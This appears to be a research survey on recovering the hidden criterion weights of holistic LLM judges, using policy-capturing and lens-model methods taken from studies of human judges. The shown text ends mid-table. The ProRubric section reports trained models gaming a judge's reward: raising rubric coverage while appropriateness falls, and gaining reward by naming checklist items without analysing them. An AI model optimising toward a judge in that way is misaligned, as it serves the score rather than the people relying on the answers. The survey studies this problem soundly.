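# Recovering the Implicit Criterion Weights of a Holistic LLM Judge

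## What it means for a judge to weight a criterion

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use LLM judges when no program can check an answer, as with an essay or a medical consultation. They often give the judge a rubric, which lists the qualities a good response should have. Each quality is a criterion. A holistic judge reads the response and the whole rubric and returns one overall score or preference. Correctness may affect that score a great deal and clarity hardly at all, but the score alone does not show this. A criterion's implicit weight is its influence on the overall score, as inferred from the judge's behaviour. Psychologists have estimated such weights for human judges for about seventy years, often by policy capturing, which means regressing many of a person's judgments on the features of the cases.

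Rubrics came to AI from educational measurement. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces a single overall judgment, an analytic rubric produces a separate score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric produces yes/no answers to minimal propositions. Holistic LLM judges tend to fall between these types, because they receive a detailed list of criteria but return one number.

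### Two routes from a rubric to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the two ways of reaching that number the names that later papers have taken up. Under explicit aggregation, the judge gives an item verdict on each criterion alone, 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and a formula combines the verdicts:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

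Each c is a verdict and each w is a weight fixed beforehand. In these experiments, a language model labelled every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid), and the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Under implicit aggregation, the judge receives the same criteria with the labels left as words, combines them internally, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This spares the developer from tuning weights but hides the weights the judge applies.

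A rubric might have three criteria: the answer is correct (Essential), complete (Important) and clear (Optional). The formula gives 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, to a correct answer that is neither complete nor clear. A wrong answer that is complete and clear gets (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0, which is also 0.5. A developer can work out this tie from the weights before the judge scores anything, and change the weights if the tie seems absurd. With implicit aggregation, nobody knows how the judge ranks two such answers until it has scored answers like them.

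Showing the judge the whole rubric is not enough to make the aggregation implicit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a mode in which the judge reads every criterion at once but still returns a verdict on each, so the verdicts are combined outside the model. The paper calls this mode "holistic", which can be confusing. It favors one criterion per call because of halo, the tendency of a general impression to pull all of a judge's item verdicts in the same direction.

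### Why the hidden weights matter

Whether a judge gives one overall score or a separate verdict on each criterion can change which AI model ranks first. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judges from different model families grade 16 models on real Brazilian Portuguese chats. When each judge read a checklist but returned a single score from 1 to 10, the most divergent pair of judges agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks, and the three judges split over first place. When the judges instead gave a yes/no verdict on each checklist item, the most divergent pair agreed on 14 ranks, and on all 16 after the researchers filtered out defective items. The holistic rankings were still close to one another (their rank correlation averaged 0.986), so most of the disagreement was between models in neighbouring ranks, but such swaps matter at the top because people read leaderboards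 to see which models are best.

Different implicit weights are a plausible cause of judges picking different winners. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They then fitted weights to each judge's overall choices and found that the weights differed. Instruction-following outweighed correctness for Gemma-4-31B, and empathy did for Gemma-3-27B. Weights are not the whole explanation, since agreement on whether the final answer was correct fell to 66.0% when the winners differed.

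A judge's weights matter more when its score is a training reward, because the model being trained will drift toward whatever the judge scores highly. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, judges read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 5, which is then used to train a model.

*Rubrics as Rewards* found that implicit aggregation worked better overall than explicit aggregation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which introduced the ProRubric reward method, compares the two more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. In the explicit condition, the judge gave a verdict on every checklist item, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. In the implicit condition, the judge read the identical checklist and returned one score from 1 to 10. A different model then graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the score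 on the case-specific criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral plainly.

Before training, the model scored 54.1 on appropriateness and 26.6 on coverage. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage to 32.1 but cut appropriateness to 26.0. Training on the implicit score raised coverage to 34.9 and cut appropriateness only to 36.7. Letting the judge do the aggregation therefore avoided nearly 40% of the loss in appropriateness. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap in appropriateness was wider, at 47.6 for the implicit score and 29.5 for the weighted sum. In science, the implicit score's advantage was only 0.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the training run.

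One control in the same paper is evidence against the explanation that the judge simply had better weights than the formula. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, zeroed the formatting and duplicate ones, and penalised needless tests, but the weighted sum still produced a model with an appropriateness of only 25.3. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports a similar result for evaluation. With criteria and item verdicts fixed, new weights or a hierarchy of criteria brought no consistent improvement. Some other set of fixed weights might still do better, but these results suggest that a holistic judge may combine criteria in a way that a weighted sum cannot, for instance by letting the value of one criterion depend on another.

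### A judge in eight scores

A hypothetical judge illustrates this dependence. It uses the rubric above, with correct, complete and clear as yes/no criteria, and always gives the same score to responses that meet the same criteria. There are eight possible combinations, each written as three digits with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 101 is a response that is correct, incomplete and clear.

| Code | Correct | Complete | Clear | Overall score (1–10) |
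|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 2 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 3 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 3 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 5 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 6 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 8 |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 9 |

Clarity always adds 1 to the score, raising it from 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 5 to 6 or 8 to 9. Completeness adds 1 to a wrong answer (2 to 3, or 3 to 4) but 3 to a correct one (5 to 8, or 6 to 9). This is sensible, since a thorough wrong answer is not much better than a brief one, but no weighted sum of the three verdicts can reproduce it. The judge also breaks the tie that the formula produced, giving 5 to the correct answer that is neither complete nor clear and 4 to the wrong answer that is both.

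### Five things called a weight

Researchers use "weight" for at least five quantities, and this judge's weight on completeness in the example is different for each. The figures below assume that the judge scores equal numbers of all eight kinds of response. Percentages in brackets are a column's values rescaled to sum to 100.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Regression coefficient | Variance share | Effect of changing the response | Effect of changing the rubric |
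|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 (50%) | 4 (57%) | 73% | +3 or +5 | needs new scores |
| Complete | 0.7 (35%) | 2 (29%) | 18% | +1 or +3 | needs new scores |
| Clear | 0.3 (15%) | 1 (14%) | 5% | +1 | needs new scores |

The stated weight is the importance that the rubric assigns to a criterion, or that the judge reports having given it. Developers commonly ask a language model to assign these weights as numbers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) replaces that request with a series of pairwise comparisons, because numerical ratings from language models can be inconsistent. A judge need not follow the stated weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the model they trained scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

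A regression coefficient describes how much higher the score is, on average across a given set of responses, when a response meets the criterion and the other verdicts stay the same. The coefficient for completeness is 2, the average of 1 and 3, although no single response in the table gains 2 from being complete. The coefficient also depends on the mix of responses. If 90% of the responses were correct, and correctness were unrelated to the other criteria, it would be 2.8.

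When the overall score is a sum, regression can recover the intended points almost exactly. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an example from human grading, where students' total marks were regressed on their criterion marks. The regression returned weights close to the whole points in the rubric and explained at least 98.5% of the variation on three of four questions. On the fourth it explained only 54%, partly because graders had judged 13 students holistically, giving them full marks while marking every criterion as unmet.

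Even under explicit aggregation, coefficients can differ from stated weights if the item verdicts are graded. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) defines the gain of a criterion as the difference between the judge's average score on responses that meet it and on responses that do not. Meeting a criterion with stated weight w and gain Δ therefore raises the total by w × Δ on average. If a judge separates right from wrong answers by 0.8 on average, and clear from unclear ones by 0.2, then under equal stated weights correctness affects the total four times as much as clarity. Equalising the gains is not an obvious fix, because when the researchers did so, the share of response groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

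A criterion's variance share is the fraction of the variation in overall scores that it accounts for. It depends on how much the responses being scored differ on that criterion. Suppose every answer in the set is correct, so the judge gives only the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9. Completeness then accounts for 90% of the variance, clarity for 10% and correctness for none, although the judge has not changed. Something similar happens in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), where spelling is worth 10 of the 100 points in a Korean writing rubric. Every LLM rating gives spelling the full 10, so spelling accounts for none of the variation among those ratings.

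People who build composite scores met the problem long ago. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, a study of school ratings in Colorado, call the intended weight "nominal" and the share of variance "effective". For uncorrelated criteria, the variance that each one contributes is

(weight)² × (variance of the criterion)

The squaring explains why coefficients of 4, 2 and 1 become shares of 73%, 18% and 5% in the example. The last 5% or so belongs to correctness and completeness jointly, because of the extra points for having both. Unequal spread can distort the shares far more. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications vary seven times as much as each of the others, and the three are uncorrelated, publications are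 49 times as important, measured by squared correlation with the total. In *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, Carlson (2014) proved that when criteria are correlated, a component has no unambiguous share of its own.

Someone who wants to improve a particular answer needs to know how its score would change if it met the criterion and stayed otherwise the same. In the example, completeness adds 1 point if the response is wrong and 3 points if it is correct. Real edits rarely change only one criterion. If the material that completes a correct answer also makes it unclear, the response moves from 101 to 110, and the 2-point gain combines the effects of added completeness and lost clarity.

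Edits can also expose influences that no criterion lists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points under the weighted sum and 1.4 under the implicit score. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test raised the weighted sum by only 0.3, because no criterion forbade it, but lowered the implicit score by 4.5, so the holistic judge evidently applied a standard that was not in the rubric. It was no better at noticing an omission, though. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 1.2 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about as much.

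The effect of changing the rubric matters to the rubric's author, who needs to know how including a criterion changes the scores. The eight scores above cannot show this, because the judge produced all of them under one rubric. If the author deleted clarity, the judge might still give clear answers an extra point out of habit acquired in its own training. Clarity would then have an effect of 1 when the response changes and 0 when the rubric does. Adding a criterion can matter a good deal. When ProRubric added one that required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the asker, the model trained on the implicit score rose from 36.7 to 44.1 on appropriateness. That gain includes everything the model learned over 300 training steps, so it is stronger evidence about the reward than about the judge. Isolating the judge's part would require scoring the same responses under both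 rubrics.

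## What studies of human judges showed about hidden weights

Policy capturing began in the 1950s with studies of clinicians who judged patients from test results. The researcher describes every case by the same set of cues, such as a test score or the seriousness of an offence. The judge gives each case one overall judgment. The researcher then fits a separate regression to each judge's judgments, because an average over people who weight the cues differently may describe none of them. With an LLM judge, the cases are responses, the cues are item verdicts, and the judgment is the overall score.

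The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced the approach in a 1955 paper. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the 1955 paper's main example, a study by Hammond's student Todd. Ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the measured IQs was 0.47. Regressions on four Rorschach cues showed that some clinicians relied on cues unrelated to IQ, while others neglected informative ones. To test the method, the researchers fitted a model of each clinician on 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, much higher than the 0.47 between the clinicians' estimates and measured IQ.

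In 2001, Dhami and Ayton published a later study of bail decisions that had most of the parts of a full design. They sent 81 British judges 41 hypothetical cases that varied on nine cues, such as the defendant's ties to the community. Seven cases were duplicates, to check whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. Seven more were held out to test the fitted models. That left 27 cases, which is few for estimating how each judge used nine cues. The judges ranked the cues by importance only after deciding the cases.

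### A good fit does not reveal the rule

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wrote the judgment J as a weighted sum of the cues:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Each X is a cue and each A is a weight, which regression estimates. Hoffman then converted the coefficients into relative weights that sum to 1:

relative weight of a cue = β × r / R²

Here β is the cue's coefficient when every variable is rescaled to the same spread, r is the cue's correlation with the judgments, and R² is the share of variance that the whole regression explains. For the judge in the eight-score example above, the relative weights are 76% for correctness, 19% for completeness and 5% for clarity. These are the earlier variance shares, rescaled to exclude the variance that no weighted sum can explain.

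Hoffman also asked how well a model should be expected to fit. Two people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues, then judged the same profiles again several days later. The best weighted sums of the cues correlated 0.948 with one person's judgments and 0.829 with the other's. Neither person repeated their judgments exactly, and no model can predict random variation, so there is a limit to how well any model of the judge can fit, called the noise ceiling. For a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the judge's test-retest reliability. The second person's reliability was 0.836, so the ceiling was about 0.914. Dividing 0.829 by 0.914 gives a corrected correlation of 0.907, which leaves 17.7% of the repeatable variance unexplained. The first person's corrected correlation was slightly above 1, which can happen through sampling error, and Hoffman concluded that a weighted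 sum was sufficient for that judge.

Even a perfect fit would not show how the judge thinks, because different formulas can give the same predictions. Hoffman gave the example of X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which are always equal when the cues are positive, so no set of judgments could show which one the judge used. He called a fitted model a "paramorphic" representation, borrowing the word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. The formula is correct and helps predict how the minerals will react, but it does not describe their structure. In the same way, a regression can reproduce a judge's scores without describing the process behind them.

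Rorer, Hoffman's colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, tested this in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*. He programmed a computer to act as 11 judges with known rules, then analysed the output as if the rules were unknown. One simulated judge multiplied its cues together, yet a weighted sum still correlated 0.88 with its decisions, and the effects of single cues accounted for almost 80% of the variance. With realistic noise added, most of the interactions between cues would no longer have been statistically significant. Years of studies had found that linear models fit people's judgments well, but those findings therefore did not show that people add up cues.

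The judge in the eight-score example has the same property. The best-fitting weighted sum, with the earlier coefficients of 4, 2 and 1, correlates 0.977 with the judge's actual scores and is never off by more than half a point. Someone who looked only at the fit would miss that the value of completeness depends on correctness.

Rorer found, however, that weighted sums fitted worse when the simulated judge took cues one at a time and stopped at the first clear signal. They would also fail if one cue reversed the meaning of another, as when detail counts in favor of a correct answer and against a wrong one. Unusual cases are the best way to tell such rules apart. In Rorer's example of medical school admissions, an applicant who is excellent on all measures but one is rejected under a weakest-link rule and admitted under a rule that counts signs of strength. An applicant who is strong on every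 measure is admitted under both, so that decision doesn't help identify the committee's rule.

### The lens model equation

Hammond took his framework from Egon Brunswik, who studied perception. In Brunswik's lens model, a person cannot observe the thing to be judged directly and infers it from several imperfect cues. The cues sit in the middle, like a lens, with the truth on one side and the judgment on the other. A researcher can run one regression on each side, predicting the truth from the cues and the judgment from the same cues. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published the form of the equation that connects them:

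rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Lens researchers call the truth "the criterion", which is not the sense that the word has in a rubric. "Ground truth" avoids the confusion.

| Term | Meaning | Correlation between | Needs ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy ("achievement") | judgments and truth | yes |
| Rₑ | Predictability of the task | truth and its prediction from the cues | yes |
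| Rₛ | Predictability of the judge | judgments and their prediction from the cues | no |
| G | Match between the two regressions | predicted truth and predicted judgments | yes |
| C | Shared knowledge that the regressions miss | the leftovers (residuals) of the two regressions | yes |

Suppose a judge weights the cues almost correctly (G = 0.9), the cues predict both the truth and the judgments fairly well (Rₑ = Rₛ = 0.8), and C is 0.1. The linear part is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. Each square root is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the remaining part is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Accuracy is the sum, 0.612, which is well below 0.9 because the cues don't perfectly predict either the truth or the judgments. Replacing the judge with a regression fitted to the judge's own judgments would set Rₛ to 1 and remove the second part, raising accuracy to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Psychologists call this replacement bootstrapping.

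Without ground truth, as is common for LLM judges, only Rₛ and the judge's own weights are available. Researchers on human judgment have faced this problem from the start. In a study by Herring that Hammond also discussed, clinicians predicted how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. There was no outcome to check the predictions against, so Hammond compared two clinicians' regressions with each other. The equation still holds if a second judge's scores replace the truth, and rₐ then measures agreement. Two judges with identical weights (G = 1), each with a predictability of 0.8 and nothing else in common, agree at only 0.64. Disagreement between LLM judges therefore doesn't by itself show that their weights differ.

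Rₛ is easy to misread because some researchers call it consistency. Dhami and Mumpower distinguish it from actual consistency, which is agreement between repeated judgments of identical cases. The judge in the eight-score example is perfectly consistent, yet its Rₛ is 0.977. An Rₛ well below the noise ceiling suggests an interaction, a curved relationship or a cue that the researcher left out.

Two meta-analyses give a sense of how human judges do. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, collected results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers. In the working paper, the averages were:

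- accuracy (rₐ), 0.55
- match (G), 0.81
- predictability of the judge (Rₛ), 0.80
- predictability of the task (Rₑ), 0.79
- shared unmodelled knowledge (C), 0.05

The regressions fitted to the judges had an average accuracy (G × Rₑ) of 0.64, higher than the judges' own 0.55. This doesn't prove that the fitted weights were right, because even equal weights can beat human judgment. In an admissions example in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, equally weighted scores correlated 0.48 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the committee's judgments.

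Two of Karelaia and Hogarth's comparisons matter for rubrics. People weighted cues less well when there were more of them, with an average match of 0.88 for two or three cues and 0.71 for more than three. C was 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when the researcher supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth took this as a sign that judges who found their own cues were using information missing from the regressions. An LLM judge that reads a full response also has to find its own cues, so it may use such information too.

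Measurement error lowers all of these correlations. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected for it in 49 tasks from 31 studies, excluding studies that gave judges feedback during the task. Average accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.45, Rₛ from 0.77 to 0.85 and Rₑ from 0.73 to 0.81. The match rose most, from 0.63 to 0.77, so part of what looked like badly chosen weights was measurement error. The size of the correction is uncertain because many studies had not measured reliability, and the researchers assumed values of 0.73 for those in medicine and 0.90 for those in psychology and education.

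### Teachers grading writing

Grading student writing is much closer to what an LLM judge does than estimating IQ from inkblots is. In *Assessment as Judgement-in-Context* (2007), Cooksey, Freebody and Wyatt-Smith compared teachers' ordinary classroom judgments with judgments against external benchmark standards. The teachers brought in work by their own students, and the researchers added 25 pieces from classrooms outside the study.

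To get the cues, the researchers coded 26 features of the texts, including paragraphing and adherence to genre, and dropped three. They then used 520 pieces of writing to combine features that tended to vary together. A cue's weight was the extra variance it explained when added to the regression, as a percentage of the total explained by all 14 cues in the final model. When cues overlap, these weights depend on the order of entry, because the variance they share is assigned to whichever cue is entered first. The researchers also had teachers think aloud while grading, which gives some evidence about the grading process that a regression doesn't provide.

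Teachers used the evidence differently depending on what they knew about the student and on the assessment framework. Cooksey and colleagues concluded that the tension between system-wide standards and local classroom knowledge affected how rich and consistent the teachers' judgments were. Weights estimated under one framework may therefore not describe the same teacher under another. An LLM judge's weights could likewise change with a new rubric.

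### Whether judges know their own weights

Hoffman also asked judges for their weights directly, by having each divide 100 points among the cues. One of the two intelligence judges gave points that closely matched the fitted weights. The other's points differed noticeably on three of the nine cues, even though a weighted sum reproduced that judge's scores almost perfectly. A counselling psychologist in the same paper described an elaborate way of judging sociability, in which some personality scores mattered only in combination. Hoffman built a model with the two combinations, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. The psychologist had overestimated the importance of both combinations. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from one person.

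Later work mostly found that the weights judges stated only partly matched the weights fitted to their decisions. The usual source for this finding is a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson offered the explanation that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and, when asked for reasons, draw on plausible theories about what ought to matter. On this account, their reports are accurate when the theory happens to be correct and wrong when the real influence isn't obvious.

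How much self-insight people show also depends on how the researcher asks. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick out their own weights from a set that included other people's. According to Dhami and Mumpower, participants were quite successful, although people in earlier studies had struggled to state their weights. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, however, 32 British family doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated themselves than the policies fitted to their prescribing, so a doctor who fails to recognise a fitted policy may just be bad at recognising policies.

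Rakow (2014) objected in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that self-insight studies estimate both the weights reflected in people's judgments and the weights those people believe they used, and that either estimate can be wrong. A mismatch between the two implies poor insight only if both methods were capable of recovering the weights they were meant to estimate.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes it possible to check how much this matters when people rate AI responses. It reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. They then held conversations in which up to four AI models answered the same opening prompt, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The study measured 12 features of the text. Seven were meant to represent qualities in the survey,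 such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length.

Length had the largest weight. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features held constant. The corresponding differences were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 0.05 for cautionary phrases. When the researchers measured qualities by the seven text features, people who said a quality was more important did not, on average, reward it more, which would be expected if stated priorities reflected real weights.

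The result depended on how the researchers measured each quality, even though the participants' statements were the same in every comparison. The researchers also scored each quality by a combination of all 12 features, chosen to predict how people perceived it, and by other participants' average perception of the AI model that wrote the answer. With all three measures in one regression, a one-standard-deviation rise in stated importance increased the reward for a quality by 0.00 points for the text features, 0.33 for the combination and 0.85 for other people's perceptions. The last effect disappeared when the researchers paired each stated priority with a different quality, so it did not reflect only a general liking for good models.

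This supports Rakow's objection. Anyone who had used only the text features would have concluded that people did not know what they valued, when the features were at least partly at fault. Why other people's perceptions worked better is less clear. They may be closer to what participants meant by "safe" or "factual", or they may be more reliable because they average over many raters. How people prioritized the surveyed qualities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length, but people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

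The fitted weights of individual participants were too noisy to compare with anything. To measure their split-half reliability, Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately on two random halves of that person's conversations. The two sets correlated at only 0.021 on average. The typical participant had six conversations, and each person's 12 weights had to be estimated from about 21 scored answers. In simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amounts, the correlation was still no higher than 0.044 for any feature. Real differences between judges can therefore exist even when there is far too little data to determine any one judge's weights.

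### Applying the method to a machine judge

Much of this applies to LLM judges. Each combination of model, prompt and settings counts as a separate judge and needs its own regression. The judge should score some responses more than once, to estimate the noise ceiling, and others should be held out from the fit. The judge's stated weights are worth collecting, but only as a separate measurement, because they may be no more accurate than a person's.

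Brunswik and Hammond also insisted on representative design, in which the cases have the same statistical properties as those the researcher wants to generalise to. For an LLM judge, this means sampling from the responses it will score. This conflicts with Rorer's lesson about unusual cases, because good responses in a natural sample tend to be good in several ways at once. A sensible compromise is to estimate the weights on a natural sample and add a separate set of mixed cases, such as correct but badly written answers, to check whether the criteria interact.

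The largest practical difference between human and LLM judges is the number of judgments they can make. The average participant in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection made 88, whereas an LLM judge can score thousands of responses, so the unreliability that spoiled the individual weights in PRISM is largely avoidable. Repeat judgments are also easier to collect from an LLM. Hoffman had to wait several days before showing the profiles again, but an LLM judge in a fresh call has no memory of having seen a response. If single scores have a reliability of 0.70 and their errors are independent, the average of four runs has a reliability of about 0.90. The weights then describe the averaged judge, which may not be the one in use if the developer scores each response only once.

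An LLM judge does not get tired or change its standards over an afternoon if it scores each response in a separate call. If one prompt contains many responses, earlier ones may affect the scores of later ones. A provider can also update the model without changing its name, which is a reason to record the exact version.

Prompt wording is a more serious problem. The order of the criteria, the score scale or the phrasing of an instruction may change an LLM judge's scores. A judge could give nearly identical scores over a hundred runs of the same prompt and still weight the criteria differently after a small rewording. Repeats therefore need to include several versions of the prompt with the same meaning.

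Cues take more work to obtain for an LLM judge than they did for Hoffman's judges. Hoffman gave his judges only a fixed list of numbers, so he knew exactly what information they had. An LLM judge reads the whole response and can react to qualities outside the rubric. Before running any regression, the researcher has to turn each response into verdicts on the rubric items, and errors in those verdicts will distort the weights.

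## Collecting item verdicts and overall scores

The regression needs a table with one row per response, containing the judge's overall score and a verdict on each criterion. The overall score should come from the exact prompt the developer uses in practice, because the aim is to explain that score.

### Who supplies the verdicts

The cheapest method is to have the judge read a response, score each criterion and then give an overall score, all in one call. But a language model's earlier output affects what it writes next, so the judge may simply average its item scores to get the overall score. The regression then fits very well, but it describes averaging that the judge did only because it was asked for item scores. Putting the overall score first doesn't help much, because the judge may then choose item scores that justify it. Scores from the same call may also share random variation. If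 the judge happens to read a response generously on one run, all the scores from that run may go up together.

Asking for item scores can change how severely a judge grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 11 LLM judges grade the same Brazilian essays both by scoring each of five competencies and by giving one holistic score from 0 to 1,000. Switching between the two methods moved some judges' average severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and the direction differed between judges. The weights may have stayed the same while the level of the scores changed, but the change is a good reason to collect the overall score in a separate call.

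The same judge can still supply the verdicts in separate calls. The coefficient for clarity then shows how much the judge's own assessment of clarity counts toward its overall score, which is usually the right quantity for implicit weights. However, a bias present in both calls also affects the coefficient. If the judge rates long answers as clearer and also gives them higher overall scores, the coefficient for clarity includes the effect of length.

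Verdicts from another model instead measure how the judge's score responds to clarity as that other model assesses it. The two measurements can differ a lot. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.532 (kappa is agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Suppose a judge adds 4 points when it judges an answer correct, it judges half the answers correct, and a second model disagrees with it on 21.5% of them all, equally often in each direction. If the criteria are uncorrelated, using the second model's verdicts shrinks the coefficient from 4 to 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.215), or about 2.3, even though the judge's behaviour hasn't changed.

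A second model is not a neutral reference either, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges against human preferences in seven languages. The five most accurate judges agreed more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28).

Human verdicts are best for testing whether the judge rewards clarity as readers understand it, but they are expensive. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour. Comparing two responses on five criteria and writing down the reasons took 12 minutes, so each pair cost about $5.

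### Halo and how to measure it

If a halo effect leads a judge to mark a response as correct, complete and clear because its overall impression is favorable, the verdicts correlate with one another and with the overall score. The regression then fits well but can't show which criterion raised the score.

Halo is hard to measure because good responses are often good in several ways, so high correlations between item scores don't prove halo. The researcher first has to remove the true differences in quality. Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves a residual. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument tend to be high on the same essays, the judge's general impression of those essays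 is a likely cause. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of competencies. It should be near zero for a judge that scores each competency independently.

The audit covered 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored every Portuguese essay three times. Only eleven did the same for the English essays, because the twelfth was withdrawn by its provider partway through the study. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

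On the Portuguese essays, the LLM judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with trained human raters on two sets of the English essays. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, or 0.148 when pooled. The LLM judges therefore seemed to show more halo than the human raters, by slightly more than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

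However, the judges and the humans had scored different essays on different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores for each set. The comparison reversed:

| English essays | LLM judges, median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

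The figures for the human raters had risen too, although their scores hadn't changed. This is probably because 11 LLM judges outnumber two people when the model estimates an essay's quality, so anything that both people noticed and the LLMs missed counts as residual. Residual halo therefore depends on which other raters are in the model, and figures from different studies can't be compared. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with humans as unresolved, partly because the second test was not in the original plan.

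Whether halo can be reduced matters more for estimating weights. In a further unplanned test, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 Portuguese essays with a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo.

Separate calls don't remove halo completely, as an early study of LLM judges suggested. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged texts in one respect at a time and asked for a separate score on each criterion. When an edit made a text contradict its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points and its score for fluency by 2.80. Instructions to consider only the named criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 reacted even more strongly than GPT-3.5 to some irrelevant damage. These models are long out of date, so the effect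 sizes probably don't apply to current judges.

### Joint and separate calls compared

Studies that compare joint and separate calls disagree about which is better, mainly because they measure different things. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gave judges an image, a question and two responses. Human annotators had chosen the better response on each criterion, and they often chose different responses for at least one pair of criteria. Trade-off sensitivity is the percentage of these mixed cases in which the judge also chose different responses for at least one of those pairs.

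| Judge | Open-ended tasks, separate → joint | Reasoning tasks, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0 → 38.8 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 → 60.7 | 78.9 → 82.6 |
| o4-mini | 64.6 → 58.7 | 83.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 → 62.6 | 75.9 → 56.9 |

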